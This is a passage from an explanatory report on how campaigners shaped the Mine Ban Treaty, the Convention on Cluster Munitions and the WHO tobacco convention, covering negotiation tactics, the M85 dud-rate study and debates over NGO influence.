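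At the Brussels conference, 97 of the 156 states attending signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stockpiles and help with clearance. Only states that supported this declaration could vote on the final text at Oslo. The others could attend only as observers, the same status as the ICBL. Governments that wanted to influence the details therefore first had to accept a total ban in public, which made it awkward to ask for exceptions later.

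### The Oslo endgame

The United States had stayed outside the process and joined only for the final drafting. That summer the Clinton administration was facing a campaign it could "neither stop nor control", in the words of the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*. Its delegation brought five linked demands and presented them as a single package:

- an exception for mines in Korea
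- a delay before the treaty took effect
- a definition that would allow anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines
- stronger verification
- a right to withdraw in a national emergency

The Spokesman-Review calculated that the proposed nine-year delay, on top of a ten-year phase-out already in the draft, could have postponed full compliance for 19 years.

The rules of the Oslo negotiations allowed a vote when states could not reach consensus, and changing the draft treaty then required two thirds of the votes. If all 97 supporters of the Brussels declaration had voted, an amendment would have needed 65 votes, so 33 states could have blocked it. A government that wanted to weaken the ban therefore needed dozens of allies.

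The table shows what happened to some of the proposals, as Maslen and Herby describe them.

| Proposal in Oslo | Proposed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover improvised devices that work as anti-personnel mines | Australia | Accepted |
| Refine the definition of an anti-tampering device | Britain | Accepted |
| Exempt mines that can harm only combatants | Australia | Rejected |
| Allow use in "exceptional circumstances" for national security | One unnamed state | Rejected |
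| Exempt activities in support of the UN command in Korea | United States | Rejected |
| Exempt anti-personnel mines in mixed systems | United States | Rejected |

Delegates were willing to adjust definitions but turned down these exceptions. Australia, Germany and Spain were ready to support some of the American demands, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. But most delegations, especially those from countries with many mines, wanted an early and unambiguous ban.

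Campaigners worked to keep exceptions out of the treaty. The Arms Control Association reported their warning that one exception would encourage other states to ask for their own. ICBL staff in Oslo wrote responses to successive drafts. When the Pentagon tried to reclassify the mines in its mixed systems as parts of anti-tank weapons, the campaign's American branch issued a press release titled "When Is an Antipersonnel Landmine Not a Mine?—When It Is American". The conference opened on 1 September, the day after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. Because she had campaigned against mines, her death drew far more press attention to the conference than most arms negotiations receive.

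The American delegation eventually gave up its geographic exception for Korea and asked for a nine-year deferral of parts of the treaty, which would still have let the United States keep mines there. On 16 September it got a 24-hour pause to look for support, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*. The next day its chief, Eric Newsom, said the delegation had not found enough (RFE/RL, 1997). Delegates agreed on the text that day and formally adopted it on 18 September. Axworthy said the pro-ban states had not been prepared "to pay any price" for American participation.

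The United States gave up without winning an amendment, but the voting rule still mattered, because under consensus it could have held up the treaty alone. Maslen and Herby also give much of the credit for finishing on time to Jakob Selebi, the South African ambassador who chaired the conference and kept the talks moving. Clinton refused to sign, saying that the United States had needed an adequate transition period and that he would not leave American soldiers less secure (White House, 1997).

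Countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (2009) counts 122 signatories, while Maslen and Herby count 121. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign.

### Why campaigners set up their own monitor

The treaty has few ways to check whether states comply. At the Bonn meeting, some governments wanted inspections like those in disarmament treaties, while others saw the ban as humanitarian law, which usually involves few inspections. The ICRC sided with the second group, noting that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons without any verification. Rutherford says NGOs also supported leaving out intrusive inspections so that more states would sign.

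The campaign decided to fill this gap. From 1998 Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch set up and coordinated Landmine Monitor, a research project to verify the treaty's implementation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. The ICBL had members in about 90 countries who could collect information locally, and a government that might block an official inspection could not veto an NGO's report. But NGO researchers have no right to enter military depots, so the project depends on what governments disclose and what others can observe.

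The monitor also gave campaigners a reason to get their numbers right. Its first report, in 1999, estimated that Iraqi forces had laid about 1.7 million mines around the time of the Gulf War, compared with an initial estimate of 9 million. Rutherford relies on it for several of his corrections to the campaign's earlier claims.

### Who deserves the credit?

Rutherford argues that NGOs put mines on the international agenda and then changed how governments saw them. He builds on the political scientist Richard Price, who argues that campaigners discredited the weapon and weakened states' authority to decide the question alone. The order of early events supports them. Armies used mines heavily in Afghanistan and Cambodia in the 1980s, but no movement for a ban followed, and governments began to act only after NGOs took up the cause.

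The Cold War also ended in those years, which gave aid groups access to mined countries and left arms negotiators with little other work. Rutherford replies that this does not explain why governments took up mines and neglected other problems, such as child soldiers. That is reasonable, but campaigners may have chosen mines partly because a ban looked achievable. Rutherford himself calls any argument that states signed because of NGOs' agenda-setting "hypothetical".

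Another explanation is that governments gave up a weapon they hardly needed. The regional pattern in Rutherford's figures for March 1999 fits this quite well.

| Region | States | Had not signed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| Africa | 48 | 8 | 17% |
| Asia-Pacific | 35 | 21 | 60% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 17 | 12 | 71% |

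States in tense regions were much less likely to sign. Public opinion predicted who joined less well. In a 1996 Gallup poll, 83% of Russians and 82% of Indians wanted their country to sign, compared with 60% of Americans and 58% of Japanese, yet of the four countries only Japan did. But the low military value of mines explains who signed better than it explains why there was a treaty in 1997. Eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years signed, so the ban also attracted states with something to lose.

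Britain is a useful test of the campaign's effect because its position changed within months while the military value of mines stayed the same. In January 1997 Princess Diana visited Angola with the British Red Cross and the Halo Trust, a demining charity, and called for a ban, contradicting government policy. Labour won the election in May and announced a ban, but reserved the right to use mines in exceptional circumstances. It soon dropped this reservation. Rutherford credits Diana and the NGOs, but Labour had promised a ban before it took office, so the change of government explains much of the shift. The campaign's effect is clearer in the later decision to drop the reservation.

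Canada has the strongest claim to have made a treaty possible in 1997. After the CCW review, most observers thought the amended protocol was the strictest agreement available, and NGOs could not call a diplomatic conference themselves. At the October 1996 meeting, Axworthy told the NGOs they were "largely responsible for our being here today", though he had a reason to flatter them because he wanted them to lobby other foreign ministers. Still, Canadian officials were sceptical at first and changed their position after several years of pressure, which is fairly good evidence of the campaign's influence. Hynek, in *Humanitarian Arms Control*, is more critical, and presents the Canadian government's dealings with Mines Action Canada as part of a shift in how states govern.

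In Norway, campaigners and the government are even harder to separate. Norwegian People's Aid helped bring about a national ban and then pushed for an international one, but Steensen, in a master's thesis, describes the organisation and the government as dependent on each other, with the government providing money and political support. The ICRC had raised legal objections to mines in the 1970s, long before the ICBL existed, but those discussions led only to the weak 1980 protocol, so its expertise was not enough without a public campaign.

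Most plausibly, NGOs made mines an international issue and made exceptions harder to defend, while Canada and its partners created a negotiation that opponents could not block. Canada would probably have had much less reason to act without the NGOs, which might have spent years trying to improve the CCW protocol if Canada had not started a separate negotiation. Mines' limited military value made it easier for both to succeed.

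Another objection is about whom the campaigners represented. Kenneth Anderson had led Human Rights Watch's Arms Project and spoke for a ban at the same 1994 Senate hearing as Rutherford. But in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines* (2000), he rejects the idea that involving NGOs made international law more democratic. He thinks the process strengthened a transnational elite at the expense of democratic politics, which he believes can only be local. Beier similarly questions whether the ICBL spoke for people in the most heavily mined areas.

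The coalition's origins support their concern, since all six founders came from the United States or Western Europe. It later gained members in many poorer countries, including a South African campaign of more than 100 organisations, and in Oslo the governments of heavily mined countries were among the firmest opponents of exceptions to the ban. So the ban probably had wide support among the people it was meant to protect, but those people could not vote the campaigners out.

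## How was the ban on cluster munitions won?

A cluster munition is a container that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Aircraft drop them, and artillery, mortars and rocket launchers fire them. One type of Israeli artillery shell spreads 49 bomblets over a circle with a radius of up to 100 metres, and one type of American rocket carries 644. During an attack the bomblets hit whoever is in the area. Those that fail to explode, known as duds, stay on the ground and can kill a farmer or a child years later. In 2007 the charity Handicap International counted 13,306 confirmed casualties worldwide, about 98% of them civilians, and estimated the true total at between 55,000 and 100,000.

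The Mine Ban Treaty did not cover these weapons, because bomblets, unlike mines, are designed to explode on impact.

### From Lebanon to Oslo

NGOs formed the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003, after American forces used cluster munitions in Afghanistan and American and British forces used them in Iraq. Several of its leaders had worked on the landmine campaign. For three years the coalition made little progress in the CCW, where many military powers saw no need for new rules.

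In the summer of 2006, Israel fired cluster munitions into southern Lebanon during a 34-day war with Hezbollah. The UN-backed centre that coordinated clearance there estimated that they had contained around four million bomblets and that perhaps a million had not exploded. Israel did not release its own figures, so the centre based the total on Israeli press reports and the unexploded share on its own judgement. By October 2007 it had recorded 943 places where cluster munitions had landed.

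At the CCW's review conference that November, about 30 countries called for action on cluster munitions, according to *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (Borrie 2008), but the conference agreed only to let experts continue discussing them. On 17 November Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that his country would hold its own conference. Delegates met in Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, and 46 of the 49 states there promised to conclude, by the end of 2008, a treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Norway was following the method of the landmine ban by setting a deadline and negotiating outside the CCW. Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru joined it in the core group that ran what became known as the Oslo Process.

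The CCW then became more active. In June 2007 the United States said it would support negotiations there, though not a ban, and in November the CCW's members agreed to "negotiate a proposal" that balanced military and humanitarian considerations. Borrie doubts that they would have agreed even to this without the Oslo Process. By January 2008 their one-page draft definition of a cluster munition contained 40 pairs of square brackets, which mark disputed wording and allowed more than 50 versions of the definition. They finished the year without a treaty text, and another attempt failed in 2011.

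Meanwhile, the Oslo Process grew from 49 states to 68 in Lima in May 2007 and 138 in Vienna that December. Most of the newcomers were developing countries that did not own cluster munitions, and some, such as Laos, had to live with unexploded bomblets. Norway and the UN Development Programme helped bring them in, and Handicap International trained and supported survivors to speak for themselves at the meetings. Richard Kidd of the US State Department complained that NGOs were using one government's money to attack the positions of others. Norway, the NGOs' main sponsor, paid for much of the campaign's research, so it is hard to separate their influence from Norway's.

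### Who has to prove what

The phrase "unacceptable harm" let governments with very different aims sign the same declaration, but it left open which cluster munitions were acceptable. About 15 governments, mostly American allies such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan, wanted the treaty to specify this. They became known as the "like-minded" states. Britain proposed to ban only submunitions that lacked a fail-safe mechanism. Germany offered the CCW a draft that would have ended the use of submunitions with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more.

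Campaigners called this approach splitting the category. They wanted states to define cluster munitions broadly, ban everything within the definition, and only then consider exceptions. The choice of approach decides which side loses when there is no evidence. If a treaty bans only the types that someone has shown to be harmful, a new type that no army has ever fired will stay legal, whereas a ban on the whole class requires the government that wants to keep the new type to show that it is safe.

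For about five weeks after the Oslo conference, the coalition's steering committee argued over whether to call openly for a ban on all cluster munitions. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, both veterans of the landmine campaign, feared that the coalition would lose credibility if it raised its demand just as 46 governments had accepted the old one. The committee finally called for a treaty "banning cluster munitions" and described the new wording as an update.

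In the autumn of 2007 the coalition's leaders began to worry that the core group would give way to the like-minded states. On 26 October its coordinator, Thomas Nash, wrote to all seven governments, as Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, recounts. He argued that splitting the category would make it easier for states to keep weapons such as the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism. The core group's next draft, dated 14 November, dropped the words "unacceptable harm" from its main prohibition. It defined a cluster munition as any munition designed to release explosive submunitions, and then listed what the term did not include:

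- (a) …
- (b) …
- (c) …

The core group had left the list blank, and any government that wanted an exception had to persuade the others to fill a space.

Nash's letter probably did more to help the core group keep a broad definition than to persuade it to adopt one. The previous draft had already used a broad definition, and Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on definitions, had a practical reason for the approach. He told Borrie that it was easier to structure the discussion around "what's out and what's in". The episode still looks like influence by Betsill and Corell's test, because the NGOs sent a message and the negotiators then produced a text that matched it.

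At the Vienna conference, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Britain argued that a weapon's accuracy and reliability should decide whether it was acceptable. They cited the ICRC, which had called for an end to "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions. The ICRC replied that these words described nearly every cluster munition and gave no grounds for exceptions. By the end of the conference, delegates had settled two of the three blank spaces, which covered munitions that release materials such as flares, smoke or chaff (which confuses radar). The like-minded states had only paragraph (c) left in which to exempt their explosive weapons.

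The like-minded states tried to reopen the text in Wellington in February 2008. MacKay refused to negotiate wording before the final conference in Dublin, and the coalition lobbied under the slogan "no changes to the text". The like-minded states had to accept a compromise in which the core group's draft went to Dublin as the basic proposal, with their amendments attached in a compendium. The Dublin rules allowed for voting, so this difference in status might have mattered if the talks had broken down.

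### Testing the 1% claim

The like-minded states' best argument for an exception was that some bomblets had a self-destruct mechanism, which is meant to detonate the bomblet if its main fuze fails. Manufacturers and several armies said that such bomblets failed less than 1% of the time, and they treated the M85 as the best available. If they were right, a treaty could allow modern bomblets and ban the old ones.

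Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid, the aid organisation of Norway's trade unions, had been thinking about testing this claim since at least May 2006, and the war in Lebanon gave her the evidence. She wrote the study with Colin King, a former British Army bomb disposal officer, and Ove Dullum, chief scientist at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Neither man was a career campaigner, which made the study harder to dismiss. Norway's foreign ministry paid for it, which is a reason for some caution because Norway was leading the treaty process. But Norway had also bought the weapon, partly because of manufacturers' test results, according to a presentation by Norwegian People's Aid.

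King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared claims and tests with what deminers found on the ground.

| Basis for the figure | M85 failure rate |
|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian test firings, 2006, average | 1.11% |
| The same tests, strongest propellant charge | 1.47% |
| Trial in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| One expert's recollection of duds in Iraq, 2003 | 4–8% |
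| Three strike sites in Lebanon, 2006 | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

Israel had not said how many shells it fired, so the researchers worked from individual sites. After distinguishing M85s from a nearly identical bomblet that had no self-destruct mechanism, they confirmed 19 sites where M85s had landed and studied six in detail. At four of these, a team from Norwegian People's Aid searched the surface and the soil beneath. The researchers established firm failure rates at three sites, all around 10%. At another, searchers found at least 20 duds on a plot 50 metres square. At a 1% failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to land there to leave 20 duds, and there was no sign on the ground of so heavy a strike.

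Deminers reported sites because they had found duds there, so the sample would miss strikes that left none, and 10% may be too high as an average for Lebanon. The study says it was not trying to estimate an average. But if its three sites were typical of contaminated ones, the 1% claim could hold only if, for each of them, there were about ten strikes of the same size that left no duds. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group put the rate at only 1.5% to 3%, but this was after a quick clearance, and the group expected a full search to find more duds. The study also left out every shell that had failed to open properly, which lowered its figures.

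The study explains why tests had been misleading. An M85 bomblet arms itself as it spins away from the shell, and its self-destruct mechanism can work only if it has armed. Many bomblets never armed because they were damaged as they left the shell or spun too fast. In the Norwegian tests, the mechanism reduced the failure rate only from 1.38% to 1.11%. The tests also used well-kept ammunition and took place on hard ground, where the main fuze works best. When someone at an ICRC meeting in April 2007 asked Dullum why armies did not test in more realistic conditions, he said that doing so in Norway would create a big problem with unexploded ordnance.

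As a fallback, some governments counted only armed duds, which they called hazardous. In the study's example, a test of 5,000 bomblets leaves 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the "hazardous dud rate" is 0.7%, which would pass a 1% limit. Norwegian scientists checked whether unarmed duds were harmless by running 133 in a cement mixer for up to half an hour, to imitate rough handling. They expected no explosions, but 32 went off.

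A failure-rate limit would also have been very hard to enforce. King and colleagues point out that even a test of 10,000 bomblets may be too small to prove a rate below 1%, and that most states keep their test data secret. Even at a 1% failure rate, the bomblets fired into Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds.

Delegations heard the findings in Vienna while they were still deciding what to put in paragraph (c). Borrie thinks the study had more immediate effect in the Oslo Process than any other and "effectively won the burden of proof battle". He was close to the events, having worked for the ICRC and the New Zealand government before joining the UN's disarmament research institute, and Norway funded his book, but his judgement seems sound. Britain, Slovakia and Switzerland went on defending self-destruct bomblets in Wellington, but the treaty agreed in Dublin has no failure-rate test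 and bans the M85. The study would probably have counted for less if the core group had asked which types were bad, because governments could then have kept arguing over whether the 10% failure rate in Lebanon applied to their own version. Switzerland had already tried this argument at the ICRC meeting, where its representative eventually conceded that confidence in the Swiss M85 rested on its assembly in Switzerland.

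Some governments have since revived the 1% claim, and Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* rejects it again.

### The exception that survived

The Dublin conference opened on 19 May 2008. MacKay held his talks on paragraph (c) in open sessions, where NGOs could hear each government's case and answer it. He often asked King, who had co-written the M85 study, for a technical opinion. Governments proposed exceptions for weapons with few submunitions, with self-destruct mechanisms or with sensors, and many people in the room could see that each proposal matched weapons in the proposer's own arsenal.

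By Thursday of the first week, MacKay had a draft that required an exempt weapon to meet several conditions at once. Norway, supported by the coalition and France, had also proposed a weight limit, and delegates added a version of it in the second week. *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010), a schedule to the British act that implements the treaty, reproduces the final Article 2, which exempts a munition with explosive submunitions only if it meets all five conditions in the table.

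| Condition in Article 2 | The M85 in its standard shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | 292 grams |
| Each can detect and engage a single target | Falls freely |
| Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism | Delay charge, not electronic |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

The limit on numbers reduces the area hit and the number of possible duds. The weight condition rules out small bomblets, which grass or soft soil can stop from exploding. A submunition that targets a single vehicle does not blanket an area, and a self-deactivating dud becomes inert when, for example, its battery runs out. Because a weapon must meet every condition, a manufacturer cannot make an old bomblet legal by adding a better fuze.

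Article 2 also has an upper limit. Submunitions of 20 kg or more fall outside the definition altogether.

Campaigners had to accept an exception to the ban. The final text allows the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, artillery shells whose submunitions search for armoured vehicles. Many African, Asian and Latin American governments had opposed any exception in paragraph (c) on principle, and some NGO representatives accused the coalition's negotiators of conceding too much. The criticism soon faded. The coalition had helped to make the exception very narrow, and Germany and France might well have refused to join without it. The like-minded states failed to get a transition period in which they could keep using banned weapons. Germany had suggested ten years in its CCW proposal.

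### How Britain changed sides

Britain fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003. That April a minister told parliament that the shell that carried them had a "proven maximum" failure rate of 2% (Hansard, 2003). In *Out of Balance* (Article 36, 2011), first published in 2005, campaigners accused officials of gathering no field data on the weapon's effects while dismissing other people's data as unproven. Britain supported the Oslo declaration in 2007 but spent the next year arguing for exceptions. In May 2008 it gave up all its cluster munitions.

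The political scientist Margarita Petrova, who has studied this reversal, describes two kinds of pressure on governments. The first is rhetorical entrapment, in which a government makes public claims that opponents can then hold it to. The second is normative enticement, the attraction of being seen as a moral leader. *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (Petrova 2019) extends the second idea to both the landmine and cluster munition treaties, arguing that campaigners moved governments by praising them as well as shaming them.

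The British government said it was playing a leading role on cluster munitions, and in November 2007 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, said he wanted to ban those that caused unacceptable harm. NGOs compared these statements with what British diplomats said in the negotiations, and brought members of parliament to the conferences to hear for themselves. Oxfam had extra leverage because it was working with the government on the Arms Trade Treaty and could argue that Britain was damaging its reputation as a leader on arms control. On 30 January 2008 campaigners had breakfast with three cabinet ministers. The defence secretary, Des Browne, defended the M85, but the campaigners left believing that the government wanted to be part of the treaty.

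Landmine Action, a British member of the coalition, and its partners then commissioned a poll of nearly 2,000 adults, in which almost 80% said Britain should support a treaty. The NGOs told their political contacts that walking out of Dublin would be a public relations disaster, while a successful treaty would give an unpopular government some good news. On the day the conference opened, *The Times* published a letter from retired British commanders, including Sir Michael Rose and Sir Rupert Smith, asking the government to give up its remaining cluster munitions. The letter was the idea of Simon Conway, Landmine Action's director, and repeated a tactic that had worked against landmines. Two days later, Brown's spokesperson said the prime minister had asked the defence ministry to reassess the weapons.

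On 22 May Labour lost a by-election in Crewe and Nantwich, a seat it had held by 7,000 votes. In Dublin, British diplomats were still fighting hard to keep the M73, a submunition fired in rockets from Apache helicopters. On the evening of 27 May *The Guardian* reported that the government was preparing to scrap its whole arsenal of cluster munitions, and the next day Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those in service.

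The campaign's influence is easier to see in Britain's case than in most of the Oslo Process. The government was sceptical, had not sponsored the campaign, and changed its position after months of lobbying aimed at ministers. But other things made the change easier. Britain could not stop the treaty, and Borrie reports that the Irish hosts knew they would get one with or without it, so staying out would have left Britain isolated without saving the weapon's reputation. Britain also accepted wording that protected its military cooperation with the United States, on the same evening as the *Guardian* story.

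### What campaigners lost in Article 21

The United States did not attend the Dublin conference, but it lobbied its allies about how the treaty would affect joint operations, an issue diplomats called interoperability. Article 1 of the treaty forbids states to assist anyone in using cluster munitions. A British or Canadian officer in a NATO headquarters might break it by helping to plan an operation in which American aircraft used them. Two days into the conference, Stephen Mull of the State Department claimed that the treaty could also keep American warships out of disaster relief, because most carried the weapon. Borrie says this puzzled even officials from other NATO countries.

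The conference's Irish president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh, gave the subject to a Swiss ambassador, Christine Schraner Burgener. She consulted fewer than 20 delegations because she thought the issue mattered mainly to American allies. The coalition had argued effectively in MacKay's open sessions, but now it had far less chance to challenge the proposals or brief sympathetic governments about them.

The result was Article 21, which requires members to encourage other states to join the treaty and to discourage them from using cluster munitions. It also allows members and their soldiers to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty that might use these weapons. Members still may not use the weapons, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munitions. Campaigners objected that this leaves unclear whether members may give many ordinary kinds of help,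 such as refuelling an aircraft or supplying intelligence for a strike.

Britain had also asked for a clause allowing members to host the forces of states that did things the treaty forbids. It is legally responsible for American bases on its territory, including Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, where the United States was likely to store cluster munitions. Many delegations saw the clause as a loophole, and O'Ceallaigh dropped the word "host" to get an agreement. The treaty therefore does not specify whether a member may let an ally keep cluster munitions on its soil, and governments have interpreted it both ways.

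On Wednesday 28 May the coalition's representatives asked O'Ceallaigh for a late change to spell out the ban on assistance. He met them together with diplomats from Britain and Canada. Canada would not accept any more changes, and O'Ceallaigh told the campaigners that the text would stay as it was. He worried that they might denounce the treaty, which would have damaged its legitimacy.

Within hours, O'Ceallaigh did change the text for Lebanon. Its delegation would not agree to the treaty unless the word "strongly" was added to a passage encouraging states that had used cluster munitions to help clear them. O'Ceallaigh asked the British, who got approval from London in two minutes, and then read the new word out to the conference as a "correction". Lebanon's request was smaller than the coalition's, which would have changed the rules on military alliances. But Lebanon was also a state whose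 refusal might have led others to reopen the package, while the coalition was an observer and could only express disappointment.

The 107 participating governments adopted the treaty by consensus on 30 May, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*. It entered into force on 1 August 2010.

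## How did health groups shape the tobacco treaty against the industry?

Canada and Norway each had to move talks on a weapon out of a deadlocked UN forum to get a ban negotiated. Health groups that wanted a tobacco treaty did not need another forum, because the WHO ran the negotiations itself and its leaders wanted them to succeed. The groups' main obstacle was the cigarette companies, which sold a legal product in almost every country, employed lobbyists in many capitals, and could usually find a trade or finance ministry that was worried about jobs.

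### An idea that the WHO took up

The WHO's constitution had allowed its member states to make treaties since 1948, but by 1993 they had never done so. That year Ruth Roemer, a public health lawyer at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Allyn Taylor, a legal scholar who had written about this power, proposed using it against smoking. In May 1996 the World Health Assembly, in which every WHO member has a vote, asked the WHO's director-general to start developing a convention. Little happened until 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, took over the WHO and made tobacco one of its priorities.

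Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in October 2000 and took six sessions. On 21 May 2003 the Assembly, which then had 192 members, unanimously adopted the FCTC, according to Multinational Monitor's *Controlling Big Tobacco* (2004). A framework convention like this one sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to later protocols. Campaigners wanted as much detail as possible in the convention itself because they expected the industry to use a vague treaty as an excuse for weak national laws.

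The WHO's backing gave campaigners a secretariat, a schedule and a body with the power to adopt the treaty. The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns had needed a friendly government to provide these. But governments still had to agree first, because, as Marten and Smith point out, the WHO could not begin until the World Health Assembly had passed its resolution. Canada was a strong supporter. Brazil and Thailand had already restricted tobacco at home and saw the treaty as a chance to lead other countries and secure their own laws.

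The WHO also had to negotiate with all its members, whereas in Oslo in 1997 only states that had already endorsed a total ban on landmines could vote on the text. The United States, Japan and Germany, which Multinational Monitor describes as the industry's main defenders, took part throughout the tobacco talks in Geneva and could try to weaken every article. In return, the treaty got nearly universal support, and by 2025, 182 countries and the European Union had joined it.

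The WHO would probably have produced some kind of treaty without the NGOs, since its director-general was committed to one and a majority of members had asked for it. Even Anna White, who worked for Essential Action, a group that took part in the campaign, writes in her Multinational Monitor article that the WHO started and drove the negotiations. She credits NGOs with making the treaty strong.

### The Framework Convention Alliance

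NGOs formed the Framework Convention Alliance in 1999, as the WHO prepared the treaty talks. By early 2004 it had more than 200 member groups in 93 countries. A second network, led by the American corporate watchdog Infact, had more than 75 groups in 50 countries, and many organisations belonged to both. Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a nonprofit in Washington, served as the Alliance's secretariat for 17 years. The Alliance's first director, Laurent Huber, recalls that ASH's board told him to do everything he could to support the treaty (Huber and Arendt-Manning, 2025, *WHO FCTC*).

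Members argued over positions among themselves, reached a consensus and presented it jointly to governments. During sessions they met daily to coordinate messages and press releases. Between sessions they kept in touch by email and lobbied their own governments, using whatever methods suited their country.

Much of their work was technical. Many poorer countries sent small delegations with little knowledge of tobacco policy. The Alliance gave them issue papers, invited them to lunchtime seminars with experts and suggested wording for the treaty. Its members also lobbied delegates in the corridors and held separate briefings for African governments.

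Every morning of the talks, the Alliance published a bulletin that explained the issues under discussion, reported what each government was saying and exposed the industry's tactics. Its back page gave the Orchid Award to a country that had done well by public health the day before, and the Dirty Ashtray Award to one that had done badly. Many delegates turned to the back page first, according to Multinational Monitor. Mary Assunta, a Malaysian member of the Alliance's steering committee, said that some governments complained to the Alliance about the awards and even raised them in plenary sessions. The landmine campaign's "good guy" list had also ranked governments in public, but the bulletin did it daily, while delegates could still change their positions.

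Other tactics were aimed at the press. A "death clock" in Geneva counted the people tobacco had killed since the negotiations began. Activists dressed as Mr. Butts, a giant cigarette, delivered petitions. Before several sessions, members of Infact's network demonstrated outside the offices of Philip Morris and British American Tobacco (BAT), two of the biggest international cigarette companies. American groups first asked their government to improve its position, but as the negotiations neared their end they asked it to leave the talks. They displayed a ten-foot pack of Marlboro, labelled "U.S. Pack of Lies", outside the health department in Washington.

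After the Assembly adopted the treaty, the Alliance worked to bring it into force. As the 2004 deadline for signatures approached, its members went door to door among the UN missions in New York. The Alliance then ran workshops in all six WHO regions and gave small grants to groups campaigning for ratification. In total, 168 states signed, and the treaty entered into force on 27 February 2005, less than two years after its adoption. Huber and Arendt-Manning say only that this work "may have contributed" to the speed.

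### What delegates and researchers credit to the NGOs

Huber and Arendt-Manning both work for ASH, so they have an interest in the Alliance's reputation. Brundtland, whose warm praise they quote, had the same aims as the campaigners. Gregory Jacob, a member of the US delegation, is a better source because he disagreed with many of the Alliance's positions and had nothing to gain from flattering the NGOs. In a law journal in 2004, he wrote that they had "exerted tremendous influence over the course of the negotiations", compared them to seasoned Washington insiders, and described much of their information as valuable and accurate. However, officials may also find it convenient to blame skilful lobbying for a result they disliked.

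Hadii Mamudu and Stanton Glantz, tobacco policy researchers, reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 study based on interviews and archival documents. They found that the Alliance influenced countries' positions through its newsletter, shaming, symbols and work with the media. They also found that the internet helped it mobilise groups around the world, and that the Alliance gained influence by presenting tobacco as a global public health issue.

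Raphael Lencucha and his colleagues studied Canadian NGOs in more depth. *Beyond idealism and realism*, by Lencucha, Ronald Labonté and Rouse, uses documents and 18 in-depth interviews to examine how these groups dealt with their own government. *The Role of Non-governmental Organizations in Global Health Diplomacy*, by Lencucha, Anita Kothari and Labonté, identifies five roles that NGOs played: monitoring, lobbying, passing on knowledge, offering technical expertise and helping others to take part. *Enacting Accountability*, by the same three researchers, examines how Canadian NGO representatives held governments to account in a negotiation where many governments had a financial stake in tobacco.

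These studies are better evidence of what the NGOs did than of what would have happened without them, because Canada supported the treaty from early on.

Africa is a better test because some of its governments did not support a strong treaty at first. Akinbode Oluwafemi of Environmental Rights Action in Nigeria said the special briefings did much to strengthen the region's support after some initial resistance. Muyunda Ililonga of the Zambia Consumer Association recalled delegates realising that tobacco was not benefiting their economies, while the industry was looking to Africa for its future customers. Both men helped lead Infact's network, so neither is neutral. The World Bank had already published the economic argument in 1999, so the NGOs may have mainly brought it to delegates who had not read it. That would still count as influence under Betsill and Corell's definition.

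Economic interests persisted. *Influence of the WHO framework convention on tobacco control on tobacco legislation*, a review of policy in Cameroon, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Togo, found that only Malawi had not joined the treaty. Malawi depends heavily on tobacco exports.

Hatai Chitanondh, a Thai delegate who worked closely with NGOs, gave Multinational Monitor the most specific account of a protest affecting the talks. He had been proposing that the treaty put health above trade, and an American delegate had spoken against him at every session since the second. In the final round, NGOs lined up outside the negotiating room with signs telling the Americans to go home. When Hatai repeated his proposal, the Americans stayed silent and left a small group of other tobacco-friendly states to oppose it. The protest apparently changed who spoke against the proposal, but the treaty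 still has no rule that gives health priority over trade.

The United States changed its public position soon afterwards. The treaty forbids reservations, which are declarations exempting a state from particular clauses. American officials were still trying to have them allowed that spring, but they dropped their opposition just before the Assembly met to adopt the text. When *Washington Post* reporters asked Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, to explain the shift, he replied, "someday I will tell you."

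Multinational Monitor does not claim the reversal as a victory for campaigners. It calls the reason a mystery and suggests that the tobacco industry may have told the administration to go ahead, seeing political benefits in supporting a treaty the country would never ratify. A simpler possibility is that the United States was isolated and could vote for the text without being bound by it. It signed in May 2004 and has never ratified. The reversal is therefore poor evidence of NGO influence on Washington. The awards and protests probably did more to encourage smaller governments, which could see that the United States had little support in the negotiations. Hatai said that delegates from developing countries kept telling him they were not afraid of the United States.

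### What the companies were doing

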